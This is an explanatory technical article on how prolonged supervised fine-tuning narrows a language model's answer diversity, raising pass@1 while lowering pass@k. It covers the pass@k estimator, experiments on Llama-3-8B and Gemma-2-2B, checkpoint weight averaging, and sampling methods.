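# Loss of answer diversity and pass@k in over-trained language models, and inference-aware fine-tuning

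## Drawing many answers and scoring them with pass@k

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model, a program trained on a large body of text to continue any text it receives, to a particular task. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the most common form, developers train the model further on example prompts paired with reference answers. They usually judge the result by how often a single answer is right. When a computer can check answers, as with programming exercises and formal proofs, a user can also draw hundreds of answers and keep one that passes. If SFT goes on too long, a model often gets better at solving a problem in one try but worse at solving it in many, because its answers to any one prompt become nearly identical. Researchers call this narrowing diversity collapse. Some of them now fine-tune models with losses that account for how many answers the user will draw, which is called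 inference-aware fine-tuning.

### Sampling, temperature and the training loss

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The sampling program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore diverge at any token, and an early difference may lead to a different method and final answer.

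Temperature, written T, sets how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The program divides every score by T before converting the scores to probabilities, which amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1 have probabilities 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. At T = 0 the program always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), so every run gives the same answer. The best temperature depends on the number of tries. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT models on Python code from GitHub to produce a family called Codex. They found that T = 0.2 was best for one try and T = 0.8 was best for a hundred in a version with 679 million parameters.

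Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the probabilities a model gives to different answers. The usual objective is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference answer, averaged over the training examples. A reference answer with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average, and one pass through all the examples is called an epoch. The loss does not reward correct solutions that differ from the reference. Since probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the reference answer takes probability from other texts, some of which may be correct.

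### What repeated sampling buys

A model can often solve a problem it usually gets wrong if it is given enough attempts. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by drawing up to 10,000 answers per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues with unit tests to check each repair, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the issues in one attempt and 56% within 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. On competitive programming problems, the much smaller Gemma-2B went from solving 0.02% in one attempt to 7.1% within 10,000. Repeated sampling does not always help. The Pythia models solved none of those programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

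Drawing many answers can also save money. At 2024 prices, five DeepSeek attempts per issue solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue solved 24% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Defining and estimating pass@k

Let p be the probability that one sampled answer to a given problem is correct. If the draws are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is

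pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@1 is just p. For a test set, pass@k is the average of this quantity over the problems. A problem with p = 0.1 needs seven tries for better than even odds, and one with p = 0.001 needs 693. Test sets tend to contain many problems of the second sort, which gives the averaged curve a different shape from the curve of any single problem. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) works this out: on one problem the shortfall from certain success shrinks exponentially with k, but the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls only as a power law, because the hardest problems keep yielding slowly long after the easy ones are settled.

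Nobody observes p directly. An evaluator could draw exactly k answers per problem and note whether any passes, which is right on average but noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues instead draw a larger number n (200 in their case), count the c correct ones, and compute the share of all possible groups of k that contain at least one correct answer:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct and k = 5. Of the 252 possible groups of five, 56 contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true value, because any group of k independent answers has probability (1 − p)^k of containing no correct answer, and the formula averages over all such groups.

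Putting the observed rate c/n straight into the definition underestimates pass@k on average, because it treats the k answers as draws with replacement from the pool of n, so the same failure can be drawn twice. In the example, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67. With many samples the bias almost disappears. For 50 correct answers out of 200 and k = 10, the shortcut gives 0.944 instead of 0.948 (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The bias matters more when k is a sizeable fraction of n. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) applies the shortcut to 100 samples for k as high as 32, so its figures are probably somewhat low on hard problems, though the bias affects all the models it compares.

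### Why better single answers can mean worse pass@k

On a single problem, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is pass@1, so raising pass@1 also raises pass@k for any k. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) prove this as a lemma in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, then use a two-problem example to show that raising average pass@1 doesn't always raise average pass@k.

Model A gives a single answer to each of the two problems with probability 1, and it is right on one of them. Model B gives the right answer to each problem with probability 0.1 and a wrong answer with probability 0.9.

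| Answers drawn (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 6 | 50% | 47% |
| 7 | 50% | 52% |
| 20 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 50% | 99.9% |

Model A gains nothing from further tries because it keeps repeating the same two answers. Model B's pass@k is one-fifth of Model A's at k = 1 but higher from k = 7 onward.

The derivative of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). At k = 64, it equals 64 when p is zero, about 0.08 when p is 0.1, and practically nothing when p is 0.5. When k is large, raising p therefore barely improves pass@k on a problem the model already solves half the time, but even a small increase in p can greatly improve it on a hard problem. If a training run moves one problem from p = 0.5 to 0.95 and another from 0.05 to 0.001, average pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 47.6%, but average pass@64 falls from 98% to 53%.

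Pass@k measures variety only indirectly, because variety raises the score only when it produces a success. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) compares models from different training methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their scores at k = 8 and k = 32 overlapped heavily, but one model's correct solutions were about 15% less varied in their three-word sequences than those of the others. The wording comparison used two training runs per method, and the pass@k comparison could have missed real differences of two or three percentage points.

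### Choosing one answer from the pile

pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k sampled answers is correct, so it doesn't measure how hard it is to find the correct one. A user who draws 64 answers generally wants one back, and the usual way to choose it is best-of-N, which draws N answers, scores each with a verifier, and returns the highest-scoring one. The verifier can be a set of unit tests, a proof checker or a trained scoring model. If it makes no mistakes, best-of-N accuracy equals pass@k at k = N.

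Proof checkers come close to that ideal. Unit tests are less reliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code, and that for 35 of 122 competitive programming problems, the tests rejected solutions listed as correct. For word problems, usually only the final number is checked, so a solution with bad reasoning can pass by luck. Brown and colleagues also read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to GSM8K problems that had reached the listed answer, and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them, which suggests that guessing accounts for little of the success on that test.

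Drawing many samples helps much less without a reliable way to check them. Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested this with Codex-S, a version of Codex fine-tuned further on correct standalone functions. It solved 37.7% of their programming problems with one sample. When they drew 100 samples per problem, using the unit tests to choose one raised this to 77.5%, but choosing the sample with the model's highest average log-probability per token raised it only to 44.5%.

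Using a learned verifier to choose an answer also adds a risk, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the verifier scores highly. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer and used it to pick from 100 candidates. With this verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Accuracy improved up to 400 candidates and then declined.

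Majority vote draws several answers and returns the most frequent final answer, so it needs no verifier. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for step-by-step reasoning, on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree with one another more often than mistaken ones do. With 40 samples, it raised the GSM8K accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. Unlike pass@k, majority vote doesn't benefit from more samples when a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one, because the vote converges on the model's most probable answer. Model B above, which puts probability 0.9 on a wrong answer, scores 99.9% at pass@64 but essentially zero by majority vote.

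Real models show a smaller version of the same gap. When Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples instead of 100 from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of harder problems, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any method that chose one answer, by vote or with a learned scoring model, was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A drop in pass@k therefore matters to someone with a proof checker but may not matter to someone who picks an answer by vote.

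### The first report of the effect

Cobbe and colleagues came across the conflict while fine-tuning a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to generate candidate solutions for their verifier. They trained it with cross-entropy loss on the 7,500 GSM8K training problems for 100 epochs. On the test problems, accuracy with one guess at T = 0 rose almost throughout, even though the loss soon began to worsen. The share of test problems solved at least once in 100 guesses at T = 0.7 peaked within the first few epochs and then fell.

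They attributed the decline to repetition. A model that sees the same data again and again becomes, in their words, "increasingly uncalibrated and overconfident", so its samples cover too little of the space of possible solutions, and the damage shows only when someone draws many samples. They treated this as expected and moved on to the verifier. The temperature was the same all along the 100-guess curve, so a change of setting cannot explain the decline, but we can't tell from the curve whether a higher temperature would have prevented the decline in the later checkpoints (copies of the model saved later in training).

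Their remedy was to stop training early. They trained the models that answered once for 20 epochs, but trained the models that generated candidates for the verifier for only 2, because the diversity of solutions "begins to collapse after this point". Two epochs is still common advice, now for other reasons as well. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends adding fresh examples and keeping the epoch count near two. In its experiments, training beyond that point worsened the loss on held-out examples and the ability to follow instructions, although the judged quality of answers on the trained task held up. For example, after Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on a customer-support task, its accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 0.73 at two epochs to 0.34 at eight.

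## Llama-3-8B on MATH: why longer training lowered pass@k

Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline they saw to overconfidence but did not measure it. Chen, Raventós and colleagues measured it in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Meta's open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on 12,000 problems from MATH and used 500 for testing. MATH is a collection of competition problems graded from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. They started from the base model because Meta's instruction-tuned version might already have been trained on MATH problems.

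The model learned to write only the final answer, with no reasoning before it. Each answer is a few tokens long, so its exact probability is the product of its token probabilities. Training used cross-entropy loss and ran for four epochs of about 190 updates each. The team repeated the experiment with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and also tested the smaller model on the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder American competition.

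| Model and test | Epoch | pass@1 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH | 1 | 4.4% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 8B, MATH | 4 | 7.4% | 44.5% | 63.0% |
| 70B, MATH | 1 | 5.9% | 68.8% | 84.2% |
| 70B, MATH | 4 | 7.9% | 44.2% | 65.9% |
| 8B, AIME 2024 | 1 | 0.2% | 30.5% | 80.5% |
| 8B, AIME 2024 | 4 | 1.9% | 15.2% | 35.8% |

Three more epochs raised the smaller model's pass@1 on MATH by two-thirds but lowered its scores at both of the larger budgets by about 20 percentage points. The standard error of a score on 500 problems is about two points, so the choice of test problems can't explain a fall that large. The larger model declined just as much. Its pass@1 peaked at 8.2% in the third epoch, but its pass@256 fell in every epoch after the first.

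The model answers without writing anything down and rarely solves a competition problem that way, so these scores measure something close to educated guessing. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Pass@k* that when answers are numbers, pass@k at large k partly reflects the number of guesses. Every AIME answer, for example, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would score 0.1% with one try, 23% with 256 and 98% with 4,000. The score at 4,000 tries is higher than that of either checkpoint in the table. The drop from 80.5% to 35.8% therefore shows that the model's guesses became much less spread out, but it is only weak evidence about the model's mathematical ability. Random guessing would do worse on MATH, where answers are more varied and include fractions and formulas, but the same caution applies to the scores at 4,000 tries.

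### How confidence on one answer uses up the tries

Chen, Raventós and colleagues attribute the decline to overconfidence. After several epochs of cross-entropy training, the model assigns a probability close to 1 to many of the reference answers it has seen. It also puts more probability on its top answer to each new problem, and that answer is usually wrong. When a user then draws hundreds of answers, most of them repeat that wrong answer.

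Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to a wrong answer and one-hundredth of the remainder, or 0.005, to the correct answer. The chance of finding the correct answer in 256 tries is 72%. If further training raises the wrong answer's probability to 0.95 and the correct answer still gets one-hundredth of the remainder, the correct answer's probability falls to 0.0005 and the chance of success falls to 12%. Greedy decoding returns the same wrong answer in both cases, so single-answer accuracy at T = 0 would not change.

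To check this explanation, the team looked at the probability the model gave to its greedy answer on each test problem. These probabilities rose from epoch to epoch. By the end of training, the model was highly confident in many of its answers, but only a small portion of those were correct. The 70B model showed the same shift, as did the 8B model on AIME.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports a related pattern in several other models, including Llama-3.1 and two sizes of Gemma. It compares the average log-probability of a model's outputs after the first epoch of fine-tuning with the value at the end. Confidence and quality mostly rose or fell together. When they moved in opposite directions in these models, confidence more often rose while quality fell than the reverse.

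Models trained with the team's remedy, a loss that limits confidence, kept more of their pass@256. This is better evidence that rising confidence lowers pass@k than the fact that confidence rose as pass@k fell, which doesn't prove causation.

### The best confidence for a given number of tries

How confident should a model be if a user will draw k answers? Rank the model's possible answers to a problem from most to least probable. Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the probabilities the model gives them, and let c₁, c₂ and so on be the chances, across all problems, that the answer at each rank is the correct one. Then the expected score is

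pass@k = 1 − Σ cᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^k

For k = 1 this reduces to Σ cᵢqᵢ, and the best policy is to put all the probability on the top answer. For larger k, drawing the same answer again adds nothing, so spreading the probability over several answers improves pass@k.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues offer two lemmas that bound the best value of q₁. For the upper bound, suppose that the correct answer is among the top m with probability at least 1 − ε. Then

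q₁ ≤ 1 − (m − 1)r / (m − 1 + r), where r = [(1 − c₁ − ε) / ((m − 1)c₁)]^(1/(k − 1))

The lower bound needs only the chances for the top two answers:

q₁ ≥ 1 − (1 − c₁ + c₂)t / (1 − c₁ + c₂ + c₂t), where t = (c₂/c₁)^(1/(k − 1))

Both r and t approach 1 as k grows, which lowers both bounds. The model therefore needs to put a high probability on its most likely answer if the user draws only one or two answers, but a low probability if the user draws many.

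The lemmas assume that the model is calibrated in the sense that an answer it ranks higher is at least as likely to be correct as one it ranks lower (c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ c₃ and so on). The team proved that the best policy for any k has this property. They also extracted a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B's 16 most probable answers to each problem and found that accuracy fell roughly steadily with rank. The assumption is weaker than calibration in the usual sense, which requires answers given a probability of 0.8 to be right 80% of the time, so a model can satisfy it and still be badly overconfident.

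The bounds as printed don't hold in every case. Suppose four possible answers are correct with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. With k = 100, m = 4 and ε close to zero, the upper bound is 0.256, which is below the lower bound of 0.275. The true optimum is 0.257. Each proof assumes that one way of dividing up the remaining probability is the extreme case, which isn't always true. The conclusion still holds, because the optimum can be calculated directly. In this example, the best probability to give the top answer is 1 for k = 1, 0.63 for k = 2, 0.33 for k = 10 and 0.26 for k = 100.

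A more practical limitation is that the analysis gives the model the same set of probabilities for every problem. A model that could identify which problems it had solved would get the highest pass@k by putting nearly all its probability on one answer for those problems and spreading it over several answers for the rest, because high confidence is harmful only when the favored answer is wrong.

### Easy problems do the damage first

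The team then asked which training problems cause the overconfidence. They paused training at two points in the first epoch, after 11% and 86% of the data. At each point they grouped training problems the model had not yet seen into batches by difficulty level, and computed the direction in which a cross-entropy update on each batch would move the weights. They then calculated whether a small step in that direction would raise or lower a test loss based on pass@256.

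Early in the epoch, problems of every difficulty level lowered the test loss. Later, level 2 problems no longer helped and level 1 problems raised the test loss, while harder problems still lowered it. The model was also more confident on the easier problems, even though it had not trained on them.

Since these problems were new to the model, repetition can't fully explain the damage. An update on an easy problem that the model already answers confidently does little to improve its answers to that problem, but can still sharpen its answer distribution on other problems. This explanation fits the data, but the test covers only one very small step at a time, so it doesn't show how a model trained entirely without the easy problems would score.

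### Cross-entropy is a different objective from pass@1

Chen, Raventós and colleagues attribute the fall in pass@256 to a mismatch between training and use, arguing that minimising cross-entropy amounts to maximising pass@1. The two are equivalent for a single problem with one correct answer, since raising p lowers −log p, but not for a set of problems, because pass@1 averages the probabilities and cross-entropy averages their logarithms.

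In the earlier two-problem example, Model A has the higher pass@1 because it puts all its probability on one answer to each problem and is right half the time. But its cross-entropy on the two problems is infinite, because it gives one correct answer a probability of zero. Model B gives each correct answer a probability of 0.1, so its cross-entropy is 2.3. Even if Model A gave the correct answer it missed a probability of 0.005, its cross-entropy would be 2.6, still higher than Model B's. Cross-entropy on the test problems therefore favours the model that spreads its probability over more answers.

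*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the relation exact with a standard series for the logarithm:

−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

Cross-entropy on the correct answer, −log p, equals the sum of (1 − p)^k / k over all k ≥ 1. Since (1 − p)^k is 1 − pass@k, this loss penalises failure at every sampling budget k, with weight 1/k, and pass@1 enters only through the first term. The difference from training on pass@1 alone matters most on hard problems. A small increase in p raises pass@1 by the same amount whatever the value of p, but it lowers −log p in proportion to 1/p, so the incentive is 500 times stronger at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5.

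The same series can be used to estimate how the test loss changed. Chen, Raventós and colleagues report the 70B model's scores at 1, 16, 256 and 4,000 tries. Interpolating between these scores on a logarithmic scale and summing the terms suggests that the average of −log p on the test problems rose by about 1.2 between the first epoch and the fourth. This is equivalent to the probability of the correct answer falling to less than a third of its earlier value on every problem. The estimate assumes that the team sampled at T = 1 and that the first-epoch model would not fall behind the fourth-epoch model beyond 4,000 tries.

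Longer training therefore made the model worse at its own training objective, as measured on new problems. On the training problems, cross-entropy pushes p towards 1, which raises pass@k for every k. But the model carries the certainty it learned there over to problems where it doesn't know the answer, and pass@k falls, which makes this a failure of generalisation. Pass@1 hides the failure because it increases with the problems the model now confidently gets right and barely drops when p falls from 0.005 to 0.0005 on the others.

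If overfitting caused the drop in pass@k, training on new problems or stopping earlier might help. Users who sample many answers would need a different loss if cross-entropy were simply the wrong objective for them, but a new loss can also help limit overfitting.

### What the loss on held-out examples can reveal

If the diagnosis is right, the loss on examples held out of training should help detect a drop in pass@k that pass@1 doesn't reveal. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models including Llama3-8B on worked solutions to mathematics problems. As they repeated the data for more epochs, single-answer accuracy kept improving while the loss on held-out solutions rose, eventually sharply. That loss also helped them predict how much the models would gain from later reinforcement learning, which relies on the model sampling correct answers.

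Stopping training when the loss starts to rise would reduce accuracy for someone who wants only one answer. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trains a model to imitate a stronger one on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. In 10 of 11 runs with a logged loss curve, the loss on held-out demonstrations was lowest after the first epoch, but the best pass@1 always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing checkpoints by loss would have lowered pass@1 by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. The comparison used one sample per question, so it doesn't show what happened to pass@k.

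When to stop training therefore depends on how many answers the user will sample per problem. A user who samples hundreds has reason to stop near the lowest held-out loss, while a user who samples one has reason to train longer. If answers can be checked, it is safer than following either rule to measure pass@k on held-out problems, with k set to the number of answers the user plans to sample.

It is safer because a falling loss doesn't guarantee that pass@k is improving. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through a mix of two kinds of graph, one more common than the other. The divergence between the model and the source of the data, which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, fell throughout training. They also measured the coverage profile, which is the share of the source's answers to which the model gives a probability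 at least N times lower than the source does. For large N, this got worse in the second half of training.

The models could not fit both kinds of graph well. Late in training they improved on the common kind and got worse on the rare kind, but their average performance still improved. Drawing N answers can make up for a probability that is somewhat too low, but not for one that is far more than N times too low. Chen, Huang and colleagues liken their result to the one with Llama-3-8B. Pass@k fell in both cases, but the causes seem to differ. The estimate above implies that Llama's test loss rose, while the graph models' test loss kept falling. Early stopping based on held-out loss would have helped with Llama but would not have caught the problem in the graph models.

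### A milder effect with written-out reasoning

Chen, Raventós and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on full MATH solutions, so that it wrote out its reasoning before answering, as most current models do. Pass@k declined less severely. The model's confidence in its most common final answer also rose less, as their explanation predicts. Many lines of reasoning can lead to the same final answer, so the answer's probability is the sum of theirs. The model can assign higher probability to each step it learned and still reach different answers across samples. The loss is also less closely tied to pass@k, because cross-entropy is computed on one particular written solution, while pass@k counts any text that ends in the correct answer.

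In some experiments, pass@k doesn't decline at large k. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with written-out reasoning and saved checkpoints between 1 and 5.8 epochs. Pass@1 rose from 15.1% to 18.7% and pass@10 from 66% to 70%, while pass@64 stayed between 89.7% and 93.2%. The model's predictions still narrowed, with entropy (a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens) falling by almost half at the start of its answer.

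Written-out reasoning may not be the only reason for the difference. Aphale and Liu used half the learning rate of the Llama experiment, and they trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights to the model and trains only those. Their test also left little room for pass@64 to change, since the model solved about nine in ten problems within 64 tries at every checkpoint.

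## Gemma-2-2B on school arithmetic: collapse to one line of reasoning, and weight averaging as a repair

Dang and colleagues studied the decline in pass@k in two small open-weight models that write out their reasoning, Google's Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-0.5B (about half a billion). They fine-tuned the models for ten epochs on worked solutions to 30,000 reworded problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets. Several rewordings can share one original, so the models were probably trained on many of the underlying problems more than ten times. The team then sampled 100 solutions to each test problem, normally at a temperature of 0.8. Pass@1 kept improving throughout training, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then declined.

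### How the solutions narrowed

The team measured the variety of Gemma-2-2B's solutions to GSM8K problems in three ways. Answer diversity is the number of distinct final answers divided by the number of solutions. Operation diversity is the same ratio for distinct sequences of arithmetic steps, which a program can extract because GSM8K solutions consist of simple calculations such as 5 + 3 = 8. For semantic diversity, a separate model turns each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The team averaged the similarity between solutions to the same problem, so a higher average means less variety.

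Variety fell steadily on all three measures. The drop in distinct answers partly reflects higher accuracy, since a model that is right 90 times out of 100 can give at most 11 different answers. Accuracy alone explains the drop in operation diversity less convincingly, because many word problems can be solved correctly in more than one way. Dang and colleagues conclude that the model came to put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem. The main Llama-3-8B experiments could not have shown this, because that model wrote only final answers.

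### Success rates near 0 or 1

If a model writes nearly the same solution to a problem every time, its success rate on that problem, p, is close to 1 when the solution is right and close to 0 when it is wrong. The team estimated p for each GSM8K test problem from the 100 samples and plotted the distribution at successive checkpoints. The average p, which is pass@1, rose with training. But the values also moved towards 0 and 1, leaving fewer problems in between, where extra tries help.

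Dang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias, by which they mean the average error 1 − p over the test problems, and the variance of p. They prove that

pass@k ≤ 1 − [(mean error)² + variance of p]^(k/2)

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that for k ≥ 2, the average of (1 − p)^k is at least [the average of (1 − p)²]^(k/2). The average of (1 − p)² equals the squared mean error plus the variance of p. The upper bound on pass@k therefore falls if success rates become more uneven while the mean error stays the same.

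The bound is exact at k = 2 for any test set, but it can be very loose at larger k, as these three invented test sets show. All three have a pass@1 of 50%.

| Success rates in the test set | Variance of p | True pass@10 | Bound at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.25 | 50% | 97% |
| Half at 0.2, half at 0.8 | 0.09 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 18% at 0, 64% at 0.5, 18% at 1 | 0.09 | 82% | 99.5% |

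The last two sets have the same mean and variance but differ by 13 points in pass@10. At large k, pass@k depends mainly on how many problems have a success rate close to zero, which the variance indicates only roughly. The bound also fails at k = 1, where it would limit the first test set's pass@1 to 29%.

So the bound helps explain why uneven success rates hurt pass@k, but it doesn't predict how much pass@k will fall. At large k, the bound can move in the opposite direction from pass@k. In the earlier two-problem example, training lowers pass@64 from 98% to 53% but raises pass@2 from 42% to 50%, so the bound rises for every k.

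### The same pattern in a linear classifier

Dang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on points from two overlapping clouds to show that confidence alone can cause the effect. The classifier multiplies each of a point's 1,000 coordinates by a weight and adds up the results. It predicts one cloud if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. The further the total is from zero, the closer the predicted probability is to 0 or 1.

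With so many weights, the classifier can separate its training points perfectly. After that, training keeps making the weights larger, because larger totals make the predictions more confident and lower the cross-entropy on those points. Wrong predictions on new points also become more confident. Suppose a test point gets a total of 0.5 on the wrong side of zero. The classifier samples the correct label with probability 0.38, so ten tries almost always include it. If all the weights grow tenfold, that probability falls to 0.007 and the chance of success in ten tries falls to about 6%.

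In the team's experiment with 400 test points, success rates moved towards 0 and 1, pass@1 rose and pass@k fell, much as in the language models. Because there are only two labels, tossing a coin would score 99.9% at k = 10. The example shows how growing confidence can lower pass@k, but it doesn't reproduce the narrowing of reasoning within a solution.

### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

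The team's repair is to average the weights of two checkpoints. Wortsman and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 as WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. They wanted fine-tuned models to cope better with data unlike their training examples, and they averaged each fine-tuned model with its pretrained original. Dang and colleagues instead use a checkpoint from early in fine-tuning, in most cases the one saved after the first epoch:

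w = ½ w_early + ½ w_late

Each weight in the new model is the average of the corresponding weights in the two checkpoints. The result is a single model, so sampling takes no more compute than before, and averaging requires no training.

Averaging two models' weights differs from averaging their probabilities, and for unrelated networks it would usually produce nonsense. It can work for checkpoints from the same run because models on the straight line between their weights often perform well too, a property known as linear mode connectivity. Nobody has a full theory of why the midpoint should be better than both ends. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) offers linear mode connectivity as a geometric interpretation of its merging results but leaves that question open.

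In Dang and colleagues' experiments, weight averaging restored almost all the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1. For a range of mixing proportions, the averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. Equal weighting worked reasonably well in every case they tried. For a fixed early checkpoint, both metrics improved when the other checkpoint came from later in training. A developer could therefore keep training for as long as pass@1 improves and restore diversity by averaging afterwards.

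Unlike many gains in pass@k, this one carried over to methods that must pick a single answer. On MATH500, a set of 500 MATH test problems, the averaged Gemma-2-2B scored 5 to 7 points higher than the last checkpoint when the team chose answers by majority vote or with a learned scoring model. The gap widened with more samples. The averaged model's higher pass@1 probably contributes to these gains.

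The averaged models were also better starting points for reinforcement learning. The team continued training on another 30,000 reworded problems with GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of solutions to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. If all the solutions in a group are equally good or bad, the model learns nothing from them, so much of the training is wasted on a model that repeats itself. Training from the average reached a higher pass@1 with less data than training from the last checkpoint. It also did better than training from the checkpoint with the highest pass@4.

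Repairing diversity before reinforcement learning matters because reinforcement learning may not restore it. An earlier workshop version of the work, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, reports that neither reinforcement learning nor self-improvement restored the lost pass@k. The same researchers prove in a simplified setting that standard reinforcement learning does not increase diversity among good strategies.

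### Early stopping gives up accuracy

An alternative is to stop training when pass@k peaks, but this gives up the later improvement in pass@1. Some developers accept that loss when they plan further training. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to use software tools while reasoning. It used pass@k and solution length to choose which fine-tuned checkpoint should go on to reinforcement learning. It also tested reinforcement learning runs started from epochs 1, 8 and 16. The runs from epochs 1 and 16 eventually collapsed, even though pass@1 was higher at epoch 16 than at epoch 8.

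Lost variety may not be the only reason. The mismatch between the probabilities computed during training and those computed during sampling was about five times as large at epoch 16 as at epoch 8, and such a mismatch can destabilise reinforcement learning by itself. The result still supports the warning against choosing a checkpoint by pass@1 alone.

### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Raising the temperature also requires no retraining. Dang and colleagues tried values from 0.7 to 1.6 on Gemma-2-2B. Higher temperatures raised pass@k, but no checkpoint reached the level of the final averaged model. Sampling at T = 1.5 reduced the variance of p, but the average error went back up.

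One reason is that temperature acts on every token, including those with only one sensible choice. Suppose a solution has 100 such tokens, and at each one the model gives the right token a probability of 0.999 and a wrong one 0.001. At T = 1, about 90% of solutions contain no error at these tokens. At T = 1.5, the right token's probability drops to 0.990 and only 37% do. The higher temperature adds variety where the solution could branch, but it also causes more arithmetic errors.

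Temperature also cannot change which token the model ranks first, so if that token is a mistake, it remains the most likely choice at every temperature. Averaging the weights can change the ranking, which may be why it reduced both the average error and the variance in these experiments.

Several sampling methods remove unlikely tokens before the draw to limit the damage. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens (this k is unrelated to the k in pass@k). Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9. Min-p sampling drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's, so it allows more choices when the top token is less likely. With Gemma-2-2B at T = 1.6, no min-p threshold the team tried matched the best pass@1 at T = 1.

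Min-p's inventors presented it as a way to combine quality with diversity at high temperatures. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) re-examined their evidence and found no advantage over older samplers on benchmarks when each method had the same number of settings to tune. Dang and colleagues' comparison on GSM8K is consistent with this finding. They tuned the temperature and cutoff for each sampler, then compared the results with an ideal procedure that is given how often the model would reach each final answer and submits the k most frequent answers once each.

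| Decoding method | pass@2, best checkpoint | pass@2, last checkpoint | pass@8, best checkpoint | pass@8, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 56.5% | 54.7% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Nucleus | 56.6% | 52.8% | 75.7% | 69.4% |
| Min-p | 56.6% | 55.0% | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| Top-k | 56.3% | 53.8% | 75.6% | 73.8% |
| Ideal | 76.0% | 73.0% | 90.1% | 87.8% |

The appendix gives these scores for Qwen-2.5-0.5B, but the main text gives the same pass@2 figures, rounded to 0.57 and 0.76, for Gemma, which looks like a slip.

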